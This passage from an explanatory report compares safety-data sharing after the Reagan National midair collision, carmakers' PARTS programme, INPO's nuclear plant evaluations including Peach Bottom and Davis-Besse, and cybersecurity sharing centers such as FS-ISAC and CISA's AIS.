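These counts overlap, so they cannot be added. Many of the 15,214 encounters were probably routine, because helicopter pilots near the airport often had permission to keep clear of airliners by sight. But in 210 of them, the aircraft came within 600 feet of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically.

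Some warnings were public. In an ASRS report from April 2024, a pilot approaching runway 19 reported a helicopter about 300 feet below. Air traffic control had given no warning, and the pilot suggested better separation between helicopters and arriving aircraft. A July 2015 report described a near miss between a helicopter and an airplane circling to land on runway 33.

### Who could not see the danger

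Some of the recorded information did not reach people who could have used it. When a helicopter without a collision-avoidance system triggers an alert in an airliner, the helicopter's crew may never find out, and the FAA had no established process for telling them. An Army representative testified that such information would have helped the Army reduce the risk.

PSA Airlines contributed to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but new data took three to six months to appear. PSA also depended on the FAA or the report-matching programme to identify the other aircraft in an alert. Neither PSA nor the pilots' union had identified a heightened risk of collision with helicopters at the airport.

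The Army's ignorance had more to do with the data it failed to collect or look for. It stayed out of ASIAS, did not ask the FAA for data, and did not routinely use what the FAA published. Its own near-miss system contained 24 reports from October 2019 to February 2025, none from the area around the airport. Pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the crash.

The Army also had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data. Defense Department policy required one, but an Army official testified that the department had declined to fund it. FAA records examined after the crash showed that helicopters exceeded the altitude limit at least once on 260 of 523 flights over 13 months on the part of Route 4 that included the collision site. Joining ASIAS would not by itself have given the Army's safety staff this information, because the Army had no flight data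 of its own to analyse.

### Why the FAA missed it

The FAA's air traffic organisation could see most of the data in the table but had trouble interpreting it. The pooled figures could have been reassuring. From February 2020 to February 2025, airliners near Reagan National received 13.9 resolution advisories per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationwide, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the collision-avoidance system does not issue resolution advisories to a descending airliner below 900 feet, so it could not issue one where Route 4 passed under the approach to runway 33. It does issue traffic advisories lower down, but about half the airliners using the airport did not record them for analysis. ASIAS analysts had noticed some risk near bridges farther from the runways, but their data was much less informative closer in.

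Radar data could have filled this gap. ASIAS had access to the ARIA data, but Homendy testified that it did not actively monitor the measurements of how close aircraft came to one another. The FAA used PDARS mainly to study air traffic efficiency.

ARIA also flags encounters for staff to review, including 874 around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. The reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken a rule and classified none of the 874 as a near midair collision. They did not normally check voluntary reports from pilots and controllers, which might have changed their conclusions.

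The FAA had no standard definition of a dangerously close encounter either. Price (2026) reported in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early estimates of how many there were conflicted with later ones. Without an agreed measure, it was hard to compare airports or to see whether the danger was growing.

The controllers' working group that had proposed moving or closing part of Route 4 also asked the FAA to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, including one where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because its charting rules used the term for hazards on the ground. FAA rules required an annual review of helicopter routes, but the agency could not produce records of any for the Washington chart.

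The culture at the tower may have weakened the warnings. One former staff member told investigators that managers often discouraged people from reporting aircraft that had come too close, because the reports made the facility "look bad". She said she had suffered retaliation for raising safety concerns. Other controllers said they felt comfortable reporting problems, and the 520 voluntary reports they filed between 2011 and 2023 are some evidence of this.

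The FAA's inaction seems to have mattered more than the gaps in sharing. The controllers first proposed removing the dangerous section of Route 4 from the FAA's charts after the near miss in 2013, but the FAA didn't remove it until 14 March 2025, about six weeks after the crash. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to review available data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause, and listed poor data sharing among the contributing factors. Wider sharing might still have helped, because an airline or a pilots' union that had seen the radar measurements could have pressed for the change or told crews to decline runway 33 when helicopters were nearby.

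### Recommendations still open

The NTSB made 50 new recommendations in January 2026. Besides the public database of close encounters, several concern the collection and use of safety data:

- The FAA should notify operators promptly when their aircraft are involved in a near collision or trigger a resolution advisory.
- The transportation department's inspector general should audit data sharing at every FAA air traffic facility and publish the results. The FAA should then bring all relevant outside parties into that work.
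- The Army should monitor flight data from its helicopters and find out why its pilots seldom use the reporting systems.

Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*, wrote on 27 July that the country was "no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. She credited Congress with significant steps but said it had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill. She called for all 50 recommendations to be carried out and did not identify any as complete. The NTSB had already closed an earlier, urgent recommendation to stop helicopters from using that part of Route 4 when runway 33 was in use. It did so because the FAA's restrictions went further than the NTSB had asked.

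### PARTS: the carmakers' version

Carmakers have adapted the ASIAS model to study driver-assistance technology. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) began in 2018, and MITRE again holds and analyses the data. *PARTS*, a page from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, reports that 13 manufacturers have contributed data and that the participants account for about 90% of new vehicle sales in the United States. The transportation department pays the full cost. NHTSA and each manufacturer have one vote each. PARTS acts only when all participants agree, so any carmaker can block a study.

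Manufacturers tell MITRE which safety features each vehicle has. MITRE then links the vehicles to police crash reports, which come mostly through NHTSA. No single company could easily do this for the whole market. Automatic emergency braking is associated with 49% fewer rear-end crashes, and 55% fewer rear-end crashes that cause moderate or worse injuries. The benefit appears larger in newer models. Systems that brake for pedestrians and cyclists have done less well. An earlier version of NHTSA's *PARTS* reports a 9% reduction in the crashes they should prevent.

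PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) looks for conditions in which driver assistance systems may work less well. It uses data from nine manufacturers on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023, and police reports from 16 states. If automatic braking worked equally well in all conditions, cars with it should make up a similar share of rear-end crashes in each condition, after allowing for who drives them and where. A larger share on icy roads would suggest that the system prevents fewer crashes there.

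Cars with automatic braking were overrepresented in rear-end crashes on wintry surfaces, on curves and among older drivers. Cars with pedestrian braking were overrepresented in crashes that injured pedestrians and cyclists aged 15 to 19. Cars with lane-keeping systems were overrepresented in crashes where a single car left the road, among drivers aged 65 and over and on roads with three lanes or with five or more.

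These are leads for further research. The analysts could not tell whether a driver had switched a system off, and they did not account for improvements in the technology between model years. An association with older drivers might reflect how those drivers use the systems.

PARTS publishes its main findings, while much of what ASIAS produces goes only to members. But PARTS reports on a class of vehicle only when at least three manufacturers have models in it, and it combines their results, so a car buyer can learn that automatic braking works but not whose system works best. The carmakers have also taken on less risk than the airlines did. They supply lists of equipment and rely on the police for information about crashes, so PARTS does not require them to tell one another about near misses or defects that only they know about.

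## How does the nuclear industry get plants to act on what is shared?

The FAA had years of warnings about helicopters near Reagan National and left the route in place. INPO, the US nuclear operators' institute, tries to prevent that kind of failure by sending teams into each plant to check whether staff have applied the lessons other plants reported. Each plant gets a private score, and a bad one can raise the owner's insurance costs and bring INPO's president before the owner's board of directors.

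### Why utilities founded INPO

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 damaged public trust in every company that ran a reactor. Utilities went on to cancel about 100 planned plants, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011), a presentation by a former utility executive. Rising construction costs also contributed to the cancellations. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that meeting the government's rules was not enough and recommended that the industry "set and police its own standards ..." (quoted in GAO, *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991).

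Utility leaders set up INPO within six months. Ellis, who used to run INPO, attributes this in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) to a shared crisis, forceful leadership by W. S. Lee of Duke Power, and an ultimatum that made membership mandatory. In 2010 Ellis testified that the accident had also shown weaknesses in how operators shared and used one another's experience (World Nuclear News, *Nuclear the example for safety culture*).

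### Event reports and plant evaluations

When equipment fails or an operator makes a significant error, the plant enters a record in INPO's database. The most urgent records are due within six business days, routine ones within 90 days and others within about a month. INPO's staff screen the records and send those with broad lessons to every member, at one of four levels. The table is based on INPO's description in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

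| Level | What INPO sends | What plants must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after significant events, or on a critical issue or worsening trend | Act on them; compliance is mandatory |
| 2 | Recommendations on a broader area of concern | Act on them; compliance is mandatory |
| 3 | News of important events and their lessons | Review it and act where appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of notable trends | Review it and act where appropriate |

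Members were submitting more than 2,000 records a year by 2007, or 30 to 40 per station, according to an account INPO wrote that year for the NRC. One station found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, damage that could have disabled the generator. Other stations read the report and inspected their own generators before any of them failed.

INPO evaluates plants about every two years and checks whether they have acted on what was shared. In 2007 a team of 15 to 20 people, including operators from other utilities, watched crews at work, tested them on simulated emergencies and checked the plant's response to INPO's recommendations. While checking one plant's response, a team found a transformer problem that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure.

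The system now puts more effort into weaker plants. A full review by 18 to 25 experts alternates with a smaller visit, whose size depends on the plant's record. Between visits, INPO staff follow each plant's data and send its managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO expected utilities to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Those people can take good ideas back to their utilities, so an evaluation also spreads information that nobody would think to put in an event report.

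### How INPO applies pressure

INPO's plant ratings grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, who wanted to know how their plants compared with its standards. The scale runs from 1 (excellent) to 5 (the plant's safety margin is substantially reduced). The evaluation team gives the score to the utility's chief executive in private, often with comments too subjective for the written report. An early hunch about a plant's management may be useful, but evaluators might not write it down if they expected the public to read it.

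A utility that resists INPO has to face its peers on the institute's board. Wallace reports that some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and that senior executives responded with a review that gave it more authority. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay starting them until they had fixed particular safety problems.

If a member doesn't respond, INPO's president can go to the member's chief executive and then to its board. The last step is suspension, which would make it harder for the company to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never suspended a member.

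Insurance also matters long before that point. Utilities buy cover for property damage and replacement power from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a collective insurer they sponsor. They have authorised INPO to send NEIL its evaluation reports, and ratings affect the premium and, according to Wallace, the coverage. Collective insurance also gives utilities a direct financial stake in one another's plants, because they share the cost of large claims. In the earlier calculation, this would raise s, the share of an accident's cost that falls on each of the other members.

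### Peach Bottom, 1984–1988

A January 1988 letter shows how these methods worked on a company that resisted them. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote it about the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, and the president of Philadelphia Electric, which owned the plant, forwarded it to the NRC (Austin, 1988). Pate had an interest in showing that INPO had given ample warning, but the NRC's records support much of his account.

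In December 1984 INPO's evaluators found performance declining and told the company's top two executives that supervision and accountability were weak. They returned earlier than usual, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Because the company's managers reacted defensively at the exit meeting, he followed up with a special letter.

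In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately about a mistake operators had made with the reactor's control rods a month earlier. The industry already knew about similar events at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them.

The company was also under pressure from the regulator, the NRC, which fined it $200,000 in June 1986 over a series of operator errors and criticised a "generally complacent attitude" among operations staff. INPO found some improvement that October and raised the rating to 4.

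Late that year the company hired six General Electric engineers to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers complained to management about what they saw, and when that had no effect, they went to the NRC. The agency validated the information it had received before acting, according to its executive director (Stello, 1988, *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*). On 31 March 1987 it ordered both reactors to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty.

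INPO then took its case to the company's directors. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that the company's basic approach to running its nuclear plants had not changed and probably would not. INPO visited Peach Bottom in September and again gave it a rating of 5. At a meeting in October the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

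In December the company refused to let INPO see its internal interviews about the sleeping, and agreed only after Pate insisted. People had told the company's investigators about an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, and about video games, rubber-band fights and operators who treated procedures only as guidelines.

Pate sent his letter to the head of the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" but placed overall responsibility on the company's head office. He noted that the company had removed operators and plant managers from their jobs, but apparently nobody above them. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. INPO normally shares its findings only with the member concerned, so wider disclosure put pressure on the company.

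Austin forwarded the letter on 29 January and wrote that management accepted full responsibility. He resigned on 3 February, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. By August Philadelphia Electric had a new chief executive, Joseph Paquette, as a letter from the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) shows. The NRC wrote that the company had produced a comprehensive response only after "considerable prodding by the NRC and other outside organizations". The agency also fined the company $1.25 million, then the agency's largest fine ever, and the reactors were still idle in January 1989, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989) reported.

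### Rees's explanation

*Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's standard history of INPO, describes the nuclear industry as a community that enforces its own standards. Rees argues that peer pressure worked because an accident at one company's plant would hurt every operator, so chief executives had reason to care about the worst plant in the country and to support INPO when it confronted a colleague. He also argues that this pressure depended on a strong regulator, because a company that ignored INPO could expect the NRC to act, with powers that INPO lacked.

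Peach Bottom fits both parts of the argument. INPO saw the plant's decline more than two years before the shutdown, but its private warnings and poor ratings did not stop the decline. The NRC then ordered the reactors shut down, which made delay expensive. This gave INPO more influence, because the company needed to convince outsiders that it had changed. It is hard to say how much INPO added at that stage, since the NRC's commissioners had also rejected the company's claim that the problems were confined to the plant.

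The first half of the argument may apply to few other industries. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which recommended a similar body for offshore oil, pointed out that airlines also suffer when one company loses the public's trust. But Ellis notes that nuclear utilities also served different regions and competed little, used almost identical technology, and had no trade secrets to protect. They therefore risked less than most companies would by telling others about a failure.

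### Did INPO make plants safer?

INPO's case is based mainly on industry averages. In the early 1980s a typical US plant produced 63% of its maximum possible output and shut down automatically about six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns in a year. Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

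Progress since then has been less even. Automatic and manual emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows. INPO says the industry's goal of halving the number of consequential events from the 2021 level "is proving to be challenging".

The early gains were large, but INPO was only one of several possible causes. Plants had to meet new government requirements after Three Mile Island. In the mid-1980s, the NRC also began to inspect individual safety systems in depth, from design to testing, after equipment failures at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio that inspectors had not foreseen when they reviewed the plant's management systems. Utilities had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns regardless of INPO's opinion, and the closure of some troubled plants would have improved the industry average.

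Every US nuclear operator has belonged to INPO from the start, so researchers have no similar non-members to compare them with. The measures are also imperfect guides to the risk of a severe accident. A plant can run for months without interruption while a dangerous fault develops, as happened at Davis-Besse.

### Davis-Besse: a known hazard

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. At the deepest point, only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

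INPO knew about this type of hazard. Its 2007 account describes notable leaks of borated water at pressurised-water reactors from the early 1980s onwards, some of which corroded parts of the reactor's cooling system. According to the account, these leaks led INPO and the NRC to increase their oversight. INPO also began specialised visits to inspect steam generators in 1996 and the vessels of boiling-water reactors in 2001, but it did not start equivalent visits for the systems that failed at Davis-Besse until 2003.

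INPO also did not give Davis-Besse its worst rating, category 5, in the years just before the discovery. It wrote in 2007 that it had not put any plant in that category for over a decade. INPO's evaluations are confidential, so it is harder for outsiders to judge what its evaluators told the plant's managers in those years.

INPO responded quickly once the damage came to light. In 2002 it sent every plant a report that treated the corrosion as a failure of safety culture as well as of maintenance. Managers and supervisors had to discuss the case, assess their own organisation's respect for safety and investigate any unusual condition they couldn't readily explain. INPO says every US plant carried out the recommendations and its teams checked that they had. The case shows that INPO could make the whole industry act after a near-disaster, though it had been slower to make plants act on the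 smaller leaks that came before.

### WANO and the lessons of Fukushima

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) extends this model to other countries. Operators founded it after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, and INPO runs the Atlanta center, one of WANO's four regional centers. *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*, by Washington, explains that WANO's reviews, like INPO's, rely on visits by people who run plants themselves. INPO collects reports from the Atlanta center's members, including companies in Canada, China, Romania and South Africa, and exchanges them with the rest of WANO.

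In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and led to three meltdowns. Reviews at US plants look different now from how INPO described them in 2007:

- WANO used to review each US plant about every six years. Its reviews now come about every four years, with an INPO visit halfway between.
- The 2007 list of technical areas for plant evaluations covered operations, maintenance, engineering, radiation protection, chemistry and training. WANO's reviews now also cover emergency preparedness, fire protection and industrial safety.
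- INPO and WANO have published joint standards so that reviewers judge plants by the same criteria worldwide.

Ellis lists emergency planning among the lessons of Fukushima, so the accident probably influenced the wider scope, though other concerns may have contributed. He also lists flooding and a long loss of power. Visiting operators can readily judge whether a crew follows its procedures, but they may be less likely to ask whether the plant's designers expected a large enough tsunami. In 2024, INPO added a standard on resilience to external threats such as extreme weather.

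WANO's pressure also varies by country. US utilities answer to INPO, a shared insurer and the NRC. Plants elsewhere in the Atlanta region follow INPO's policy on poor performers voluntarily, and their own governments regulate them. INPO says that in recent years US export controls have reduced what it can send to WANO.

### The dispute over secrecy

INPO keeps plants' ratings from the public, and in 1991 GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, objected that INPO's secrecy also reduced what the NRC published. The NRC was issuing about 90 public notices a year on potential safety problems, but it had dropped about 12 planned notices over two years because INPO had already warned the plants. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff were drafting a notice about incorrectly adjusted relief valves at three plants when INPO sent plants its own report. The NRC then dropped its notice, so the public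 was not warned.

GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even if INPO had covered the same problem. Plants must report many events to the NRC, so much of the underlying information was already public. But outsiders could not see when an expert body considered a fault relevant to other plants.

INPO told GAO that publishing its reports would make utilities less candid and more defensive. Utilities might then concentrate on meeting legal requirements, which are easier to defend in public, and give up on higher standards. In 1990, a federal court accepted that the NRC could keep INPO's event reports confidential. INPO's argument is stronger for evaluations, in which staff speak frankly about their managers, than for a warning about a valve. The NRC could publish such a warning without revealing anything a worker had told an evaluator.

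Other critics feared that the regulator was leaving too much to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the government watchdog group POGO, took its title from a 1987 complaint by an NRC official that the agency had given in to industry pressure and "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections. However, it did find that in 1982 the NRC had cut its special inspections of plant management from ten a year to between three and six because INPO was doing similar work.

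### INPO and the NRC today

The NRC checks whether plants obey the law, and INPO judges them against standards that often go further. Under a written agreement, the NRC receives some of INPO's general documents and part of its operating data, which it uses in its own oversight. NRC staff can watch some INPO evaluations if the plant's owner agrees.

INPO cannot keep a member's legal violation secret from the NRC. If its staff find something that a plant must report to the NRC, they tell the plant's managers first, so that the company can report it. If the company does not, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out.

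The NRC relies on INPO most directly in training. A board accredits plants' training programmes with INPO's support but makes its own decisions. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way to meet its training rule. NRC staff can observe the board's meetings, and former NRC executives take part in them.

If Rees is right, the current plan for fewer NRC inspections could also weaken INPO, because utilities would have less reason to listen to their peers if they expected less scrutiny from the regulator.

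## How do cybersecurity sharing centers work, and how useful is what they share?

ISACs, the cybersecurity sharing centers, mostly pass on warnings and leave members to decide what to do, whereas INPO sends reviewers into nuclear plants to check whether operators have acted on its warnings. Much of what ISACs share consists of attack indicators, which are technical traces such as the address of a server that attackers used, the domain name of a fake website or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A company that receives an indicator can block it, or search its own records to see whether the same attackers have already got in.

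### ISACs since 1998

ISACs go back to a 1998 US presidential directive on protecting critical infrastructure, much of which private companies own. The directive inspired the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), a non-profit that now has more than 5,000 members in over 70 countries, according to a profile on Brandfetch. Other sectors, including health care and retail, have their own centers, and a National Council of ISACs links them. Australia has a single center, CI-ISAC, for all its critical infrastructure sectors. Its *Operating Rules* (2026) describe it as a "trusted custodian" of members' sensitive information.

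FS-ISAC limits regulators' access to what banks share. Its *Operating Rules* bar regulators from its channels, except for authorised staff with a specific need, such as protecting the regulator's own network. FS-ISAC gives a member's information to government agencies only with that member's explicit permission, and does not name the member. Central banks and regulators have a separate forum, and FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules* also promise anonymity to participants who want it. In aviation, by contrast, the FAA sits on the committees that read pilots' reports.

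### How an indicator travels through FS-ISAC

Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment that installs malicious software, which then contacts an unfamiliar web domain. The bank's security team blocks the domain and wants to warn other banks.

The team first has to decide what to send. Its logs mix the attack with a lot of innocent traffic, and they contain the names of staff and computers. *A SoK for SoCs* (Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 18 practitioners at five organisations who routinely prepare such information for sharing. Seventeen named the risk of exposing sensitive information as a challenge, and 13 named the difficulty of picking out malicious indicators from noisy data. The practitioners did most of the work by hand or with simple scripts, and only three used large language models.

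The bank can then submit the domain through SHARE, FS-ISAC's app for threat information, or a members' chat service or email list. FS-ISAC wants submissions about attacks on members, other financial companies, or the suppliers and infrastructure they depend on. A link to a public news story does not count unless the bank can tie the story to something that happened on its own systems.

FS-ISAC's software verifies the sender, extracts the domain and adds information about it from earlier reports and outside databases. An analyst also assesses the submission. Acting as a trusted third party, FS-ISAC then publishes an alert without the bank's name, unless the bank has agreed to be identified.

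Other banks can read the alert in SHARE or receive the domain through an automated feed. The feed uses formats such as STIX, which describes threats in a standard way so that different companies' software can read the data. A bank can set its systems to block whatever arrives, which may happen before anyone there has read the alert.

The bank that sends the warning can also limit how widely it is shared, using a set of labels called the Traffic Light Protocol. *Information Sharing Traffic Light Protocol* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted an early version from NISCC, a British government center for infrastructure security, for a network of incident-response teams. Those teams adopted an international standard in 2017. FS-ISAC's rules list four labels.

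| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the original recipients |
| Amber | Staff who need it, and service providers bound to keep it confidential |
| Green | Peers, trusted government and infrastructure partners, and service providers under contract, but not the public |
| White | Anyone |

Information without a label counts as amber. Under that label, a bank that receives the domain can give it to the contractor that runs its firewall, but cannot share it with a hospital that the same attackers might target. The retail and hospitality center's policy, RH-ISAC's *Data Handling Policy*, requires anyone to get the source's explicit permission before sharing more widely. When the source is anonymous, a member would presumably have to ask through the center, which takes time. Companies must still follow FS-ISAC's restrictions on red and amber information after they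 leave.

Anonymity may also make members less willing to share. Denise Anderson, who now runs the health sector's ISAC, recalled at a 2026 conference that banks in FS-ISAC's early days were reluctant to put their names to what they shared, which discouraged others from sharing. "When they actually saw who was sharing, they shared more," she said (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). When warnings carry names, other members can get some idea of how reliable they are and see that respected competitors contribute.

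### Large and small members

FS-ISAC divides its members into tiers, which determine how many of a company's employees can use SHARE and whether its dues cover the automated feed or it must pay extra. US community banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only critical alerts, but those that do cannot use the members' platforms.

FS-ISAC does not require members to share information in order to receive it, but it does offer a mild incentive to contribute. Regional committees of members set the sector's official threat level, and FS-ISAC considers how much volunteers have shared before admitting them to these committees.

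Small companies depend on large ones because they seldom have the staff to investigate attacks themselves. Sometimes they need practical help as well as information. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran attacked US banks by flooding their websites with traffic, and mistakenly hit a small Midwestern bank with the same name as a large one. Anderson recalled that other FS-ISAC members sent people to help the bank restart operations.

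Large companies may still prefer to talk among themselves. A practitioner writing in Computer Weekly described a country whose biggest banks already had a small, trusted network and did not want to share intelligence outside it. The writer had also seen dozens of members of a global ISAC join calls and share very little of value, apparently because they didn't know one another. These are one person's observations, but they fit the finding from the Swiss group MELANI-net that members who trusted their colleagues' knowledge shared more of their own.

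### How much do different sources overlap?

Researchers rarely get access to an ISAC's data, so most measurements are of public or commercial feeds and provide only indirect evidence about closed sharing.

*Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses between December 2017 and July 2018. Some came from Facebook ThreatExchange, a closed platform through which hundreds of organisations shared data. The study grouped the feeds by the kind of threat each was said to cover and found that most addresses appeared in only one feed within their group. The share was 73% for addresses that scanned the internet for weaknesses, 88% for those that tried to guess passwords, and over 97% for the other four groups, which included spam and malicious software.

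Expensive sources had the same problem. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a market where vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. One of the researchers interned at a customer of both vendors, because the licences barred the customer from sharing the data with outsiders. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers, but on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for a group appeared in both feeds, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed the same indicator, the second vendor listed it more than a month after the first, on average.

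A 3% overlap between two vendors would mean that each had found only about 6% of all indicators, if they collected equal numbers independently and at random. The true share could be higher, because the vendors watch different customers' networks and attackers may use different servers against each target. If attackers do use different servers, though, an indicator from one victim would often have little value to another.

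Low overlap is therefore ambiguous evidence for sharing. It shows that a second source adds many new indicators, but not that any of them will stop an attack. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) takes the figures from Bouwman and colleagues to suggest that paid feeds add limited coverage. The figures do not support that, since two feeds with almost nothing in common each add many indicators that the other lacks.

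More recent work also finds little overlap. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a tool that extracts indicators from social media posts. Over 31 days, it compared 4,914 web addresses and domains with PhishTank, a public list of fraudulent websites, and more than 95% were missing from the list. Of the indicators that overlapped with six public feeds, the tool found 18.7% first.

How quickly a warning arrives depends partly on what it describes. In *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024) analysed about six million pieces of threat data that ten public sources shared between 2014 and 2023. They compared the dates with those on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and web addresses with many security scanners. About 72% of the web addresses appeared in the shared data on the same day as on VirusTotal or earlier. Fingerprints of malicious files arrived much later. This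 delay is a serious weakness because earlier research found that 54% of malicious files were active for only 24 hours.

Closed groups may get information to their members faster. Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence. One, who led a team at an oil and gas company, said it "quite often" got information earlier from other companies in its sector. Some of the others agreed, but nobody in the study measured the difference.

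### Why volume is a poor measure

Sharing programmes often report how many indicators they have distributed, but this number is easy to inflate. One feed that Li and colleagues studied reposted all its old data at the end of every month. Jin and colleagues found that 38% of the items in their data duplicated another item from the same provider.

Indicators also differ greatly in value. Li and colleagues point out that an address scanning the whole internet for decades-old weaknesses matters less than one that attackers are using against a company's sector through a flaw nobody has fixed. Larger feeds were not reliably faster either. For example, the second-largest feed on password guessing was the slowest in its group.

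Some entries do harm. Li and colleagues found that 21 of the 47 feeds included addresses belonging to popular websites, so a company that automatically blocked every address on one of those feeds could cut its staff off from legitimate services. False alarms also waste analysts' time. A security manager at an internet provider told Bouwman and colleagues that one paid source had "a negative value for us" because most of its alarms were false. A bank analyst said the team tended to ignore one trusted community because it sent so many emails, but would probably look into a message from a source that wrote only twice a year.

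Buyers in these interviews cared more about saving analysts' time than about catching every threat. They liked small, carefully chosen feeds and seldom worried about what those feeds missed. Their priorities are understandable, since analysts lose hours to a false alarm right away but may not notice a missed attack for months. Members' satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a sharing center protects them well.

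### A volunteer community with 4,000 members

A sharing group with few entry requirements can grow quickly, as the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition did. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist at the company Sophos, founded it in March 2020 to fight online crime that exploited the pandemic. Anyone could join its main discussion channels, and the group published its list of malicious domains for free. Within three months it had more than 4,000 members.

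*Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat et al., 2022) found that of the 738 people the coalition had admitted to the group where members submitted indicators, only 47 submitted anything, and ten of those made 90% of the contributions. The researchers suggest that growth may have made this worse, because members could have feared that strangers would leak sensitive indicators or use them commercially.

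The coalition also struggled to check what it received. Volunteers first reviewed submissions by hand. Later, the coalition automatically accepted a domain only if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal had flagged it. Domains with four to nine detections were supposed to get a manual review, but the few volunteers probably couldn't keep up. The rule kept false alarms low but rejected most new domains. Only about 5% of the domains members submitted in the group reached the published list. Security companies supplied most of the other domains on the list.

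As a result, the list drifted away from its purpose. Before the change, the list was much shorter, and up to 73% of its domains contained words related to the pandemic. Afterwards, that share never rose above 3.6%, and more domains contained "whatsapp" than all the pandemic-related terms combined.

Bouwman and colleagues judged whether the list helped by checking whether others had acted against each domain before the coalition listed it. For 58.4% of the domains, a company that manages domain names had already disabled the domain or Google's service for warning web browser users had already flagged it. The figure was only 25.1% for domains related to COVID-19, the coalition's original subject, so the coalition added most there.

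Quad9, a service that blocks access to malicious domains, began using the list in May 2020. Before then, it was blocking as few as 30% of the domains on the list, and afterwards it blocked almost all of them. Its users probably gained some protection, but the study did not measure whether fewer people fell for scams.

The coalition wound down after a few months, so it is limited evidence about ISACs with paid staff and vetted members. Still, its experience suggests that a center needs people who can judge an unfamiliar warning quickly. If it waits for other defences to confirm a threat, it will mostly tell members what they could have learned elsewhere. Some industry groups deal with free-riding by requiring members to contribute, but this shuts out organisations with little to offer. One such group is the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose 33 companies exchanged indicators before publishing them.

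### The government's automated exchange

The US government tried to make sharing faster and broader with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, launched in 2016. Companies, government bodies and ISACs can use AIS to send and receive indicators in machine-readable form. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report from the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives these figures. The indicator counts include defensive measures, such as rules for detecting an attack.

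| Year | Indicators shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The collapse in 2022 came mainly from the loss of one contributor. A federal agency that had been sharing about nine million indicators stopped because of security concerns, as SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA* reported. The recovery in 2024 depended on one private cybersecurity platform, which passed on data from its own customers and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. If that company left, the total could fall sharply again.

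Even in the busiest years, the shared information may have been less useful than it looks. An earlier inspector general's review of 2019 and 2020, when volume was rising sharply, found that the quality of the information "was not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats", according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*.

The inspector general blamed CISA for not doing enough to recruit and keep participants. For the 2025 report, auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, all private organisations. Those the auditors interviewed found AIS useful, but participants who valued the service were probably more likely to reply.

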